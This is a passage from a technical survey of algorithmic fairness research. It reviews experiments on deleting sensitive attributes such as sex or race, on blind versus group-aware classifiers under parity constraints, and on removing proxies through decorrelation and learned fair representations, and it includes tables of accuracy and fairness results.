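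Höltgen and Oliver also used the Swiss records to imitate the Austrian job-training system, whose own data are not public. Its designers meant it to withhold training from people at high risk of long-term unemployment, but legal and political controversy delayed it, and it had not gone into use when they wrote. A published approximation put 5 per cent of women and 3 per cent of men in the high-risk class. In the Swiss imitation with boosted trees, deleting gender reduced the share of women put in this class from 8.3 to 6.1 per cent and raised the share of men from 3.9 to 4.5 per cent. The AUC fell from 0.700 to 0.697. With logistic regression, the AUC did not change, and the difference between the sexes fell from 0.7 to 0.2 percentage points.

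This is strong evidence that a developer who would otherwise only train for accuracy should at least try deleting the attribute. Höltgen and Oliver did not compare deletion with adjusting the cut-off for each group, so their results don't show whether a model that uses the attribute could have done better still.

### Deletion with few training records

Deletion can also reduce accuracy when S adds no information. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, studied a linear setting where the other features determine both the outcome and S exactly. With enough records, keeping or deleting S would make no difference. They gave the model fewer records than features, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and assumed that training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

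In one of their examples the outcome is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training record has z₁ = 1, the other two features at zero, s = 1 and an outcome of 2. Without s, the model puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and nothing on the rest. With s, it can split the weight, 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which has a smaller sum of squares. Written out in the original features, that model predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. It has the right weight on z₂, which it never saw vary, and the wrong sign on z₃. Deleting s therefore increases the error for people who differ mainly in z₂ and reduces it for people who differ mainly in z₃. (Khani and Liang's text swaps the two groups at one point, but their later explanation fits the arithmetic.)

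Khani and Liang's general condition compares the relationship between s and the outcome in the directions that the training data cover with the same relationship in the directions that the data miss. The comparison is weighted by how much a given group varies in each. If the two relationships are similar, s is a useful guide to the unseen directions, and deleting it raises the error. A developer can't check this from s and the outcome alone, because Khani and Liang prove that deletion can raise or lower the error even if s and the outcome are independent in both the training and the test data.

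One experiment trained neural networks on 1,000 labelled photographs of celebrities to predict whether a person wears lipstick. The deleted feature recorded whether the person wears earrings.

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with the feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
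| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Deletion lowered overall accuracy by a point but raised it by almost 26 points for the smallest and worst-served group. Removing words such as "gay" and "black" from online comments had a similar effect on a model that detects toxic comments. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1 to 89.0 per cent, while the widest difference in accuracy between identity terms fell from 20.5 to 1.8 points on harmless comments and from 70.1 to 28.4 on toxic ones. But the model's accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" fell by 40 points, so people who receive abuse may judge it differently from people whose harmless comments it used to block. These experiments give stronger support to the claim that deletion lowers accuracy than to the claim that it hurts the disadvantaged.

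In a further experiment, on pairs of handwritten digits, deleting s reduced accuracy by less as the training set grew. Unlabelled records can also reduce the loss. Khani and Liang used the model with access to s to label 50,000 further photographs, then trained a model without s on both those labels and the original ones. It reached 83.2 per cent accuracy overall and kept nearly all of the gain for people with earrings only.

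### Groups that do better than their features predict

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a preference for fairness should change how an organisation uses its predictions, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups, but not the predictions themselves. This argument against deletion does not depend on data being scarce. In their example of college admissions, including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency. Rambachan, Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend the argument to regulation. They recommend that, where the people building an algorithm may themselves discriminate, regulators require disclosure and otherwise leave the training procedure unrestricted.

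Deletion can do damage on both counts, as in the second case of the experience example. Women in this case have less experience than men but perform better than men with the same amount. Suppose that experience follows a normal curve within each sex and that the employer has places for half the applicants. Ranking by the aware score selects 72 per cent of women and 28 per cent of men, and the average rating of those selected is 47.2. The blind score ranks people by experience alone, so it selects 28 per cent of women and 72 per cent of men, and the average rating drops to 45.5. The parity gap is the same size either way, but deletion moves places from women to men who perform worse.

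Höltgen and Oliver's income data are the opposite case, since women there earn less than men with the same education. The sign of γ therefore largely explains why some researchers find that deletion narrows a disparity and others find that it hurts the people it was meant to protect. A developer can estimate γ before deciding whether to delete S, if the records include it. γ may also vary with x, in which case a blind model may misrank people within each group.

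The freedom to choose thresholds also matters. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) notes that since the US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against affirmative action, colleges have had to remove race from admissions processes that previously considered it. They therefore can't follow Kleinberg and colleagues' advice. *Predicting College Freshman GPA* (Sanchez, 2025) found that excluding race and ethnicity from models of first-year grades introduced no notable bias and might even make them fairer. The study was published by ACT, which sells the admissions test used in those models. Its finding is compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues', because predictions can look fair by the usual measures and still be less useful to a college that wants to admit more students from a disadvantaged group.

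### When the recorded outcomes are biased

So far γ has stood for a real difference in outcomes. It may instead come from biased records, such as ratings from supervisors who score women below their actual performance. The algebra is the same in both cases, so a blind model keeps a share R² of the bias.

An experiment by Ceccon and colleagues fits this prediction. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad ones in the training data, trained blind classifiers on it, and tested them on unaltered records. The table shows how far the disadvantaged group fell behind in equal opportunity, the share of people with the good outcome whom the classifier selects.

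| Data | Deleted attribute | AUC of the guess | Gap, no outcomes changed (points) | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Crime | Race | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Adult | Sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Census employment | Race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Deleting the attribute gave little protection from biased records on the first three datasets, where the other features reveal the group. The blind classifiers learned to reject its members, much as an aware classifier would have. Deletion did protect people on the last two datasets, where the other features reveal little about the group. There, the false records lowered the selection rate in both groups and barely changed the gap between them.

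Biased records also distort measurements of how much accuracy is lost by deleting the attribute. The experiments on income, employment and lipstick all score accuracy against the recorded outcomes. If supervisors underrate women, an aware model scores well for predicting the low ratings, and a blind model that rates women higher appears to make mistakes. Some of the measured loss could then reflect more accurate predictions of how well people actually perform, but a developer can't tell how much from the recorded outcomes alone.

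## Experiments that delete the attribute and then require parity

After sex is deleted, the size of the parity gap depends on the other features. A developer who wants a smaller gap but may not use sex when making decisions can build a blind parity-trained classifier, which uses sex only in training. If the other features only partly encode sex, this classifier usually performs worse than group-specific thresholds. Experiments can measure how much worse it performs on particular data and identify the people who lose their places.

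### Hiring by hair length

Lipton and colleagues generated records of 2,000 imaginary job applicants and used 70 per cent of them for training and the rest for testing. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women 5, and women had longer hair. Past hiring depended only on experience. An applicant's chance of being hired was 5 per cent at 9 years, 50 per cent at 10.2 years and 99 per cent at 12 years. (The printed formulas give the longer hair to the group with more experience, but the text and the chart have it the other way round.)

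Without a fairness requirement, the classifier hired applicants whose experience was above a cut-off. It was 96 per cent accurate and hired women at 26 per cent of the men's rate. Lipton and colleagues then used a method by Zafar and colleagues, which limits the correlation between the classifier's score and sex. The resulting blind classifier hired women at 105 per cent of the men's rate, but its accuracy fell to 74 per cent. It closed the gap by giving applicants credit for long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

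A weighted sum of experience and hair length is uncorrelated with sex only if men and women have the same average score. Men average 6 more years of experience, and women about 9.7 more centimetres of hair, so for the averages to match, each centimetre of hair must count as much as 0.62 years of experience.

The formulas describe the whole population, so they can also be used to estimate how well the best aware and blind rules would do. The last two rows of the table give rough estimates for the version in which women have the longer hair.

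| Classifier | Accuracy | Women's selection rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement, experiment | 96% | 26% |
| Blind parity-trained, experiment | 74% | 105% |
| Best aware rule at parity, calculated | about 80% | 100% |
| Best blind rule at parity, calculated | about 78% | 100% |

Most of the lost accuracy therefore comes from requiring parity in a population where men and women differ so much in experience. Hiding sex accounts for only about two points, because hair length and experience together predict it fairly well. The trained classifier falls about four points short of the best blind rule. Overshooting parity explains about one of those points, and with only 600 test records, chance could easily explain another two. The rest is probably because the classifier can only divide the chart of experience and hair length with a straight line.

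The best blind rule is not linear, and it treats individuals even more strangely than a linear rule does. In these data, 20 years of experience is about thirteen times as common among men as among women, and hair of 3.5 centimetres is more than five times as common. Someone with both is almost certainly a man, so the rule rejects them. But it selects people with the same hair length and 15 years of experience, because they are slightly more likely to be women. A more flexible model could therefore regain some of the lost accuracy by rejecting the most experienced short-haired applicants, including women.

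Zafar and colleagues' method is several years old but still reasonable to test. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) compared it with a newer method on the Adult income data, with the wrong sex recorded for 20 per cent of the people in the training set. Across 100 runs, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on both fairness measures.

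### Graduate admissions with falsified decisions

The hair example is deliberately extreme, so Lipton and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on about 9,000 applications to a graduate programme in computer science. They simulated discrimination by changing the recorded decision to a rejection for 25 per cent of the admitted women. The other features revealed little about sex. A model could predict it from them with an AUC of only 0.59, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 56 per cent if the model's scores follow normal curves of equal width for men and women.

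An aware classifier can undo this kind of damage almost completely. Suppose a woman's chance of admission was p in the original records. If the changes are random, it is 0.75p in the falsified records. The women are still ranked in the same order, so a cut-off of 0.375 for women and 0.5 for men gives the same decisions as a cut-off of 0.5 on the original records. A blind classifier can only favour people whose features make them look slightly more likely to be women, and many of them are men.

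The blind classifier trained for parity rejected 43 applicants whom a classifier without a fairness requirement admitted, including 5 women. These women were rejected because of a requirement meant to compensate women for false rejections. Lowering the cut-off for women alone would not have caused any woman to lose her place.

The difference in the overall trade-off between accuracy and parity was much smaller. At equal accuracy, the blind classifier admitted women at 77.6 per cent of the men's rate, while group-specific thresholds reached 78.3 per cent. If the classifiers admitted 20 per cent of men, this would be a difference of one or two women in every thousand. The small difference does not contradict the theory, because neither classifier came close to parity, and the first small corrections reduce accuracy only slightly, even when they are made inefficiently. The experiment gives stronger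 evidence about which applicants lose places than about how much accuracy an institution loses.

Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public datasets and again found that group-specific thresholds did better than blind classifiers trained for parity. The public data matter because, as one of the paper's conference reviewers observed, outsiders cannot check the admissions results.

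Another reviewer wanted a comparison with a separate model for each group. The aware method in the experiments trained one logistic regression and used sex only to choose the cut-offs. With separate models, experience could also count differently for men and women, so the experiments may understate what an aware classifier can do. The same reviewer noted that the theorems assume the best rule is known, whereas a developer has to learn it from data. A third reviewer found the direction of the results unsurprising and thought they were mainly useful for showing the size of the loss. That reviewer added that blind parity-trained classifiers could still be the best choice where they are legal and group-specific thresholds are not.

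### Computing both frontiers

A trained classifier can perform poorly because it lacks the sensitive attribute or because the training method is poor. In *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*, Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues (2024) avoided relying on a training method by computing the aware and blind frontiers directly. They used Adult and Dutch census records, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and a dataset of law students, with race as the sensitive attribute.

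The full population distribution of real records is too complex to write down, so the researchers approximated it. For each dataset, they trained a generator (a neural network that learns to produce artificial records resembling the real ones) and used it to create a million records. An algorithm then divided these into 256 cells of similar people. Within each cell, the researchers counted how many people belonged to each group and how many had the good outcome. A classifier for this simplified population only needs one score per cell, the probability of selecting a person in that cell.

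Suppose that a cell contains 1 per cent of the population and that 70 per cent of its members have the good outcome. The most accurate classifier selects everyone in it. If a fairness requirement lowers the cell's score from 1 to 0.6, the classifier rejects 40 per cent of these people, and overall accuracy falls by

0.01 × 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.0016,

or 0.16 percentage points. The total loss is the sum of such terms over all cells. The parity gap is also a weighted sum of the scores, with each cell's weight equal to the difference between its share of one group and its share of the other. Minimising one weighted sum while keeping another within limits is a linear programme, a problem that standard software solves exactly. With 256 cells, it takes less than a second.

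In the blind programme, everyone in a cell gets the same score. In the aware programme, each cell has one score for each group, so there are 512 scores to choose.

Lazri and colleagues mostly imposed fairness measures in pairs. Besides demographic parity and equalised odds, they used equal accuracy, which requires the classifier to be right equally often in each group, and predictive equality, which requires equal selection rates among people who would fail. With the sensitive attribute available, a classifier could usually satisfy any one of the group measures exactly with little loss of accuracy, but satisfying two at once was harder. Under strict equal accuracy and predictive equality, deleting the attribute lowered accuracy by about 3 per cent on Adult and 10 per cent on the law data.

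### How well encoding predicts the loss

Lazri and colleagues measured encoding by summing the absolute differences between the groups' shares in each cell. This sum is twice the total variation distance, so full encoding gives 2. The table compares this measure with the accuracy lost by deleting the attribute, averaged over permitted violations of the fairness measures from 0 to 20 points.

| Data | Encoding (0 to 2) | Parity and equal accuracy | Parity and equalised odds | Equal accuracy and equalised odds |
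|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.92 | 0.7 points | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Dutch census | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |
| Law | 0.98 | 1.2 points | 0.3 points | 4.3 points |

How well the data encode the attribute is a poor predictor of the loss from deleting it here. Adult and the law data encode the attribute almost equally well, but under the strict requirement the loss was about three times as large on the law data. The Dutch records encode sex least well, yet the loss there was no larger than on Adult. The average loss on the law data ranges from 0.3 to 4.3 points depending on the fairness measures, even though the encoding stays the same.

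These results are compatible with the theory, which guarantees zero loss only when encoding reaches 2. All three datasets are at or below the middle of the scale, where the loss also depends on which people the features identify. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, especially with two different sensitive attributes, but they do show that a developer cannot rely on the encoding number alone.

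Equal accuracy illustrates why. Suppose an aware classifier can correctly classify at most 90 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B. Since it cannot do better for B, it can equalise the groups only by deliberately misclassifying members of A until its accuracy is 80 per cent for both. If a blind classifier starts from the same figures, its deliberate errors also affect members of B with the same records. If those records are twice as common in A as in B, and equally predictable in both, closing the ten-point gap lowers accuracy by 20 points for A and 10 for B, leaving both at 70 per cent. If the records are five times as common in A, both groups end at 77.5 per cent.

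The blind classifier therefore needs records that are much more common in one group and that it can misclassify with little loss of accuracy. Two datasets with the same overall encoding can differ greatly in how many such records they contain. This may explain the large loss on the law data, although Lazri and colleagues say only that the loss depends on the distribution.

Their plots also show that when they required equal accuracy alone, neighbouring cells, which contain similar people, often received very different scores. Adding a requirement that similar people get similar scores made the scores smoother but reduced accuracy considerably, particularly for blind classifiers. When they combined this requirement with three group measures, accuracy fell to around 50 per cent. A classifier that has to use small differences between people to distinguish groups will conflict with a rule against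 acting on small differences.

### What 256 cells leave out

Grouping people into cells removes some of the information that reveals the sensitive attribute. On Adult, an encoding of 0.92 means that the best guess of a person's sex from their cell has a balanced accuracy of 73 per cent. In one of the earlier experiments, boosted trees guessed sex from the full records with an AUC of 0.94, which would correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 86 per cent if the scores were normally distributed with equal variance for men and women. The blind classifier in the simplified population therefore has weaker proxies than a real one could have, which probably exaggerates the loss from deletion.

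The results with different numbers of cells support this for Adult. Under parity and equal accuracy, the average loss falls from 3.3 points with 16 cells to 0.7 with 256 and 0.5 with 512. On the law data, under equal accuracy and equalised odds, it falls only from 5.6 points with 16 cells to 3.7 with 512. Lazri and colleagues regard the changes from 256 to 512 cells as marginal, but accuracy on the Dutch data rose by as much as 2.4 points, far more than the difference between aware and blind classifiers there.

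The artificial records add another source of error. A million of them are enough to estimate each cell's composition under the generator, but they contain no information about the population beyond what is in the 20,000 to 60,000 real records in each dataset. Lazri and colleagues checked the generator by dividing the real and artificial records into 20 to 59 cells, depending on the dataset, and comparing how each set was spread over the cells for every combination of group and outcome. The distributions were close, with total variation distances of up to 0.06, but there were too few real records to repeat the check reliably with 256 cells. Losses below one point are therefore hard to trust, while the 10 per cent loss on the law data is more likely to be real.

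### A blind algorithm that imitates thresholds

Wilms and Heitz examined how closely a blind classifier imitates group-specific thresholds in practice. They used an algorithm by Liu and Vicente that searches for blind, parity-trained classifiers that combine accuracy and parity well.

Wilms and Heitz ran the experiment on the Adult dataset, with 5,000 records for training and 40,222 for testing. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression without sex and tried 10,000 pairs of cut-offs, one for men and one for women. They kept each pair unless another pair did better on accuracy or parity and at least as well on the other. These group-specific cut-offs clearly beat the blind classifiers along the frontier between accuracy and parity.

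To see how the blind classifiers made decisions, the researchers sorted people into 25 bands by the logistic regression's estimate of their chance of a high income, then calculated the share of each sex that a classifier selected in each band. Without a fairness requirement, the shares rose with the estimate in much the same way for both sexes. With a parity gap of 5 points, the shares for the two sexes diverged, and the classifier began selecting women at lower estimates than men. These shifts were in the same directions as those of the best group-specific thresholds.

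The blind classifier's curves rose gradually instead of jumping suddenly as they would with a threshold, so it rejected some people while selecting others of the same sex with lower estimates. This is only weak evidence of the within-group reordering that theory predicts, because the curves rose gradually even without a fairness requirement. The blind classifier and the logistic regression may simply have estimated people's chances of a high income differently.

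Wilms and Heitz raise a similar problem with the comparison of accuracy. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule uses the same cut-off for both sexes, so knowing sex gives the threshold method no advantage. Liu and Vicente's algorithm was less accurate even then, so at least part of its shortfall under a fairness requirement must come from the algorithm rather than from the missing attribute. A better measure of the accuracy lost by withholding sex would be how much the shortfall grows as the permitted gap shrinks, though this would also include any extra difficulty the algorithm has with the parity requirement.

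They call the imitation of thresholds an "anecdotic observation", since it comes from one algorithm on one dataset, but expect it to hold more generally. It is easier to find in Adult than in most datasets, because sex can be predicted unusually well from Adult's records. In the admissions data, where the AUC for predicting sex was 0.59, a blind classifier could not have separated the two curves nearly as far.

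### Records without decisions

Several of these experiments rely on old data that researchers chose for convenience. Adult and the study behind the law data date from the 1990s, and the Dutch census dates from 2001. Adult contains no applicants or decisions, so "selecting" someone means predicting that they earn more than $50,000 a year, and an error harms nobody. Such data can show how a method behaves when features and groups are related in a certain way, but the size of the loss may be quite different for a lender or employer today.

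Biased outcomes can distort these accuracy figures too. If past managers in the hair example overvalued experience, some of the 22 points of accuracy lost under the parity requirement may not be a real loss. In the admissions experiment, Lipton and colleagues created the bias themselves, so they can tell which women were genuinely rejected and which had their records changed.

Knowing the cause of a gap also helps in choosing a remedy. In the admissions experiment, a lower cut-off for women reverses the bias exactly. On Adult, the gap in incomes could reflect differences in working hours, discrimination in pay or many other causes, and a classifier with equal selection rates addresses none of them directly. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) criticise research on fair algorithms, arguing that the usual measures leave out how a disparity arose,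 who is responsible for correcting it and what happens after an organisation starts using the classifier.

They also point out that parity only compares groups. A judge who refuses parole to everyone satisfies it, but each prisoner can still complain that the judge ignored the facts of the case. A short-haired woman with 12 years of experience who is rejected for a job because of her hair length has the same kind of valid complaint, even if the classifier hires men and women at the same rate.

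## Removing the proxies as well

In the hiring experiment, the developer could stop the classifier from rewarding long hair by deleting hair length too. Experience, the only remaining feature, is also a strong proxy for sex, but deleting it would leave the employer with no way to tell applicants apart. Methods of removing proxies differ mainly in how they treat features that both reveal the group and predict the outcome.

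### Dropping correlated features

The simplest method is to delete whole features. The developer finds the feature most correlated with the sensitive attribute S, deletes it, trains a model to guess S from the remaining features, and repeats until the model does no better than chance. The developer needs to know S for the training records, but not for the people the classifier is later used on.

The method guarantees parity only if the remaining features together carry no information about S, and failing to predict S from them doesn't prove that. Two columns can each be uncorrelated with sex and still determine it jointly, like the offices and application numbers in an earlier example, and a logistic regression would not detect this. Stopping the removal early can also be a poor compromise. When Cornacchia and colleagues deleted the strongly correlated features from the Adult income data,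 they lost accuracy but could still predict sex fairly well.

Ceccon and colleagues used this kind of deletion to study how proxies interact with other faults in the data. They worked with five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. They damaged only the training and validation records, tested on undamaged ones, and repeated each run ten times. In one experiment they removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data. The table shows, in percentage points, how far that group fell behind in equal opportunity.

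| Data | Attribute | Nobody removed | 80% removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 8 | 9 | 21 |
| Adult | Marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 |
| Crime | Race | 33 | 30 | 28 |
| COMPAS | Race | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Census employment | Race | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| German credit | Age | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Skin conditions | Skin type | 9 | 11 | 11 |

Under-representation mattered much less than the falsified outcomes described earlier. When a fifth of the group's good outcomes were false, excluding the group from training entirely gave a smaller gap in six of the eight cases than including it did, though most of these differences were within the variation between runs.

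Ceccon and colleagues tested the removal of proxies only in combination with falsified outcomes. The more features they dropped, the less the gap grew as the share of false outcomes rose. Dropping features made more difference on Adult, where the proxies for sex are strong, than on the employment data, where the proxies for race are weak. The linear model predicts this, since a blind model keeps a share R² of the bias in the records and dropping proxies lowers R². So there is good evidence that removing strong proxies helps when the recorded outcomes are biased, but the experiment gives much less reason to remove them when the outcomes are unbiased.

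### Making the groups' distributions match

A developer can change a feature's values instead of deleting the feature. For a single numerical feature, the developer can replace each person's value with one that depends only on their rank within their own group. In the hiring experiment, the median man, with 11 years of experience, and the median woman, with 5, might both receive a value of 8. Feldman and colleagues proposed a repair of this kind in the paper that restated the 80% rule. The repair preserves the order within each group, but applying it requires knowing each applicant's sex.

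Lazri and colleagues describe banks in which a compliance team holds the sensitive attributes, while the team that builds the models should neither receive nor be able to deduce them. The compliance team could transform the data before handing it over.

Repairing each feature separately may leave combinations of features that reveal the group. Full decorrelation requires the whole transformed record Z to have the same distribution in every group: P(Z | S = a) = P(Z | S = b). Every classifier that uses only Z then satisfies demographic parity, because each group has the same mix of records. This holds even if the compliance team gives the transformed data to model builders who want to discriminate.

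The guarantee fails if a model builder adds back any of the original features. It can also fail when the population changes. Suppose that the compliance team at the earlier employer, where the cut-offs at exact parity were 0.60 for men and 0.40 for women, replaces each record with a single label, "high" for people above the cut-off for their sex and "low" for everyone else. Half of each sex is labelled "high". If the share of women who would succeed then rises from 40 to 60 per cent, while successful and unsuccessful women each keep the same mix of features, 58 per cent of women will be labelled "high", compared with 50 per cent of men. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a change in the groups' outcome rates can undo decorrelation.

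### The error that parity forces

Decorrelation brings parity, and parity costs accuracy when the groups differ in how often they have the good outcome. Suppose that a classifier selects a share q of each group, and that the groups' base rates are b₀ and b₁. If q is above a group's base rate, at least the excess must consist of people who would not succeed. If q is below it, the classifier must reject at least the shortfall from among those who would. The error rate in each group is therefore at least the distance between q and its base rate, and

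error₀ + error₁ ≥ |q − b₀| + |q − b₁| ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon prove this bound in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If the classifier has a parity gap, the bound falls by the size of the gap.

On Adult, 31.0 per cent of men and 11.3 per cent of women have high incomes, so under exact parity the error rates for the two sexes must add up to at least 19.7 per cent. Unlike this bound, overall accuracy depends on the sizes of the groups, and men make up 67.3 per cent of the records. A classifier with perfect information could select 31 per cent of each sex and make all its mistakes on women, which would misclassify 6.4 per cent of people. If it instead selected 11.3 per cent of each sex, it would make all its mistakes on men and misclassify 13.3 per cent. Training for accuracy therefore favours placing the errors on the smaller group, although here those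 errors mean selecting women who do not have high incomes.

Since the bound applies to every classifier that satisfies parity, it doesn't show whether removing proxies costs anything beyond parity itself.

### The frontier for fair representations

When the developer knows in advance the single decision to be made, removing the proxies need not reduce accuracy any further than exact parity does. In the employer example, selecting everyone with the label "high" is right for 70 per cent of applicants, the same as the best aware classifier under exact parity, because the label records that classifier's decision.

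In *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024) measure the unfairness of a representation (the transformed record) by the total variation distance between the groups. They prove in general that, when the goal is accuracy, the best representations achieve the same tradeoff between accuracy and fairness as the best classifiers under a limit on the parity gap.

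Kozdoba and colleagues also compute this frontier without training any representation. They train a separate model for each group to estimate each person's chance of the good outcome, and sort people into bins by that chance. Everything else about a person can be discarded, because two members of the same group with the same chance can be treated the same without making prediction or fairness worse. They then prove that some optimal representation never merges two bins from the same group, so each of its values comes from at most one bin of men and one bin of women. Finally, they choose how much of each bin to merge with which bins of the other group, so that prediction suffers least while the total variation distance stays within the limit.

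On a health dataset and two sets of census income records, the resulting curve matched or beat five methods of learning fair representations at almost every point. No method can beat the true frontier, so the exceptions presumably come from estimation error. The transformation is allowed to use S, so this is the aware frontier. It also covers only one outcome. The employer's "high" and "low" labels would be of little use for predicting which applicants need training. A representation meant for many purposes will generally lose more.

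*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) estimates two frontiers. The first is the best achievable with the available features. The second is the best achievable with any data, because it depends only on how the outcome and S are related. At exact parity on Adult, the second would be the 6.4 per cent error above. The distance between the frontiers shows how much might be gained from better data. The estimates come from training an encoder repeatedly with different weights on fairness, so poor training could place the frontiers too low. Even so, most existing fair methods and most of the more than 1,000 pre-trained models tested fell far short of them.

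### Decorrelating after the classifier is fair

To measure how decorrelation affects accuracy and fairness, Lazri and colleagues returned to the simplified populations of 256 cells from their earlier comparison. They started with the most accurate classifier that met a given pair of fairness requirements, then looked for a way to move people at random between cells so that the groups' distributions matched while the same classifier stayed accurate and within its fairness limits. They could move each group differently when S was available, but otherwise had to apply the same rule to everyone in a cell.

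The table shows the remaining difference between the groups, on a scale from 0 (none) to 2 (complete separation), and the accuracy lost, in percentage points. The difference started at 2 with S available. Without S, it started at 0.92 for Adult, 0.56 for the Dutch census and 0.98 for the law data.

| Data | Fairness requirements | Difference left, with S | Accuracy lost, with S | Difference left, without S | Accuracy lost, without S |
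|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Parity and equal accuracy | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Adult | Parity and equalised odds | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Adult | Equal accuracy and equalised odds | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| Dutch census | Parity and equal accuracy | 0 | 1.7 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| Dutch census | Parity and equalised odds | 0 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| Dutch census | Equal accuracy and equalised odds | 0.20 | 2.1 | 0.19 | 1.9 |
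| Law | Parity and equal accuracy | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Law | Parity and equalised odds | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Law | Equal accuracy and equalised odds | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.07 | 1.0 |

Decorrelation was nearly complete for most pairings, and accuracy usually fell by about 2 points or less. Lazri and colleagues also paired each group measure with a rule that similar people receive similar scores. Accuracy losses were mostly in the same range, but they reached 6.1 points on the Dutch data and 5.6 on the law data when the group measure was equal accuracy and S was available.

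All these losses are measured relative to a classifier that was already fair. They exclude the accuracy it lost by meeting the fairness requirements, so they do not measure the accuracy lost by removing sex or race from ordinary data. The additional loss should be small, because if a classifier satisfies parity exactly, moving everyone it selects into one cell and everyone it rejects into another makes the groups match without changing any decisions. The reported figures average over strict and looser requirements, and much of the loss probably comes from closing the gaps that the looser ones allowed.

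The exceptions have a similar explanation. Full decorrelation requires equal selection rates, but equal accuracy and equalised odds do not. When base rates differ, a classifier can have equal selection rates and satisfy equalised odds only if its decisions are unrelated to the outcome. To keep the classifier useful, the transformation has to leave some of the difference between the groups.

### Learned representations

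A developer cannot delete hair length from a photograph as they could delete a column from a table. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called the representation, from which a final layer makes the decision. A common way to remove S is to train a second network, the adversary, to predict S from the representation, and to adjust the first network so that the prediction fails. This method needs S only during training. Parity would follow if no possible adversary could predict S better than chance, but in practice the developer learns only that one particular adversary failed.

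Zhao and Gordon tested this method on Adult, giving the adversary more and more weight.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 |

Up to a weight of 5, the network closed most of the gap while adding less than one point of error. The last step added 3.5 points of error and barely narrowed the gap. At that setting the lower bound on the summed error rates is 19.7 − 2.8, or 16.9 per cent, less than half the actual sum. The bound therefore explains little of the error in this experiment. Much of the error was present before the adversary was added, because the features don't determine income, and the final increase looks like a failure of training.

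Experiments by Parikh and colleagues support an earlier finding that most well-known methods do not remove information about group membership from the representation. They also suggest that the good results reported for these methods came from leaving this information in. A method that did remove most of it reduced the parity gap on the Adult data from 40 to 4 points, but also reduced the AUC for predicting income from 0.89 to 0.79. On the Dutch data, the gap fell from 30 points to 1 and the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71.

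*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) attaches two small trainable modules to a frozen image model, one to recognise the target, such as whether a person is smiling, and one to recognise the sensitive attribute. It adds random noise to the sensitive module's output, joins the two outputs, and trains the final classifier on the result with a penalty on the parity gap. For smiling, with gender as the sensitive attribute, accuracy rose from 89.6 to 93.1 per cent and the gap fell from 16.4 to 9.1 points. For wavy hair, accuracy rose from 84.4 to 87.8 per cent and the gap fell from 37.8 to 30.4 points. Since both measures improved at once, the original classifier was well below the frontier. Much of the reduction in the gap for smiling came from the parity penalty, which lowered it to 11.1 points without the sensitive module or the noise.

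The evidence that the method hides gender is weaker. An attacker trained on the joined representation guessed gender with a balanced accuracy of 51.7 per cent, barely above chance. But an attacker trained only on the output of the smiling module, which the joined representation contains unchanged, reached 68.6 per cent, so the first attacker had failed to use information that was available to it. Averaging 50 noisy versions of the same person's sensitive output raised the figure to 92.3 per cent. Tang and colleagues say that the design doesn't guarantee complete separation.

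All these methods need S during training. Ni, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to do without it in *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*. They had noticed that the error rates of a blind logistic regression on COMPAS differed between racial groups by at most 13 percentage points for predictions with less than 60 per cent confidence, but by 35 to 37 points for those above 80 per cent. Their method lets a model trained on the uncertain cases influence one trained on the confident cases, and adds learned noise to the features. This may narrow the gaps, but the method does not guarantee it, and a developer who never has S cannot check whether it did.

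### When a proxy is also a legitimate predictor

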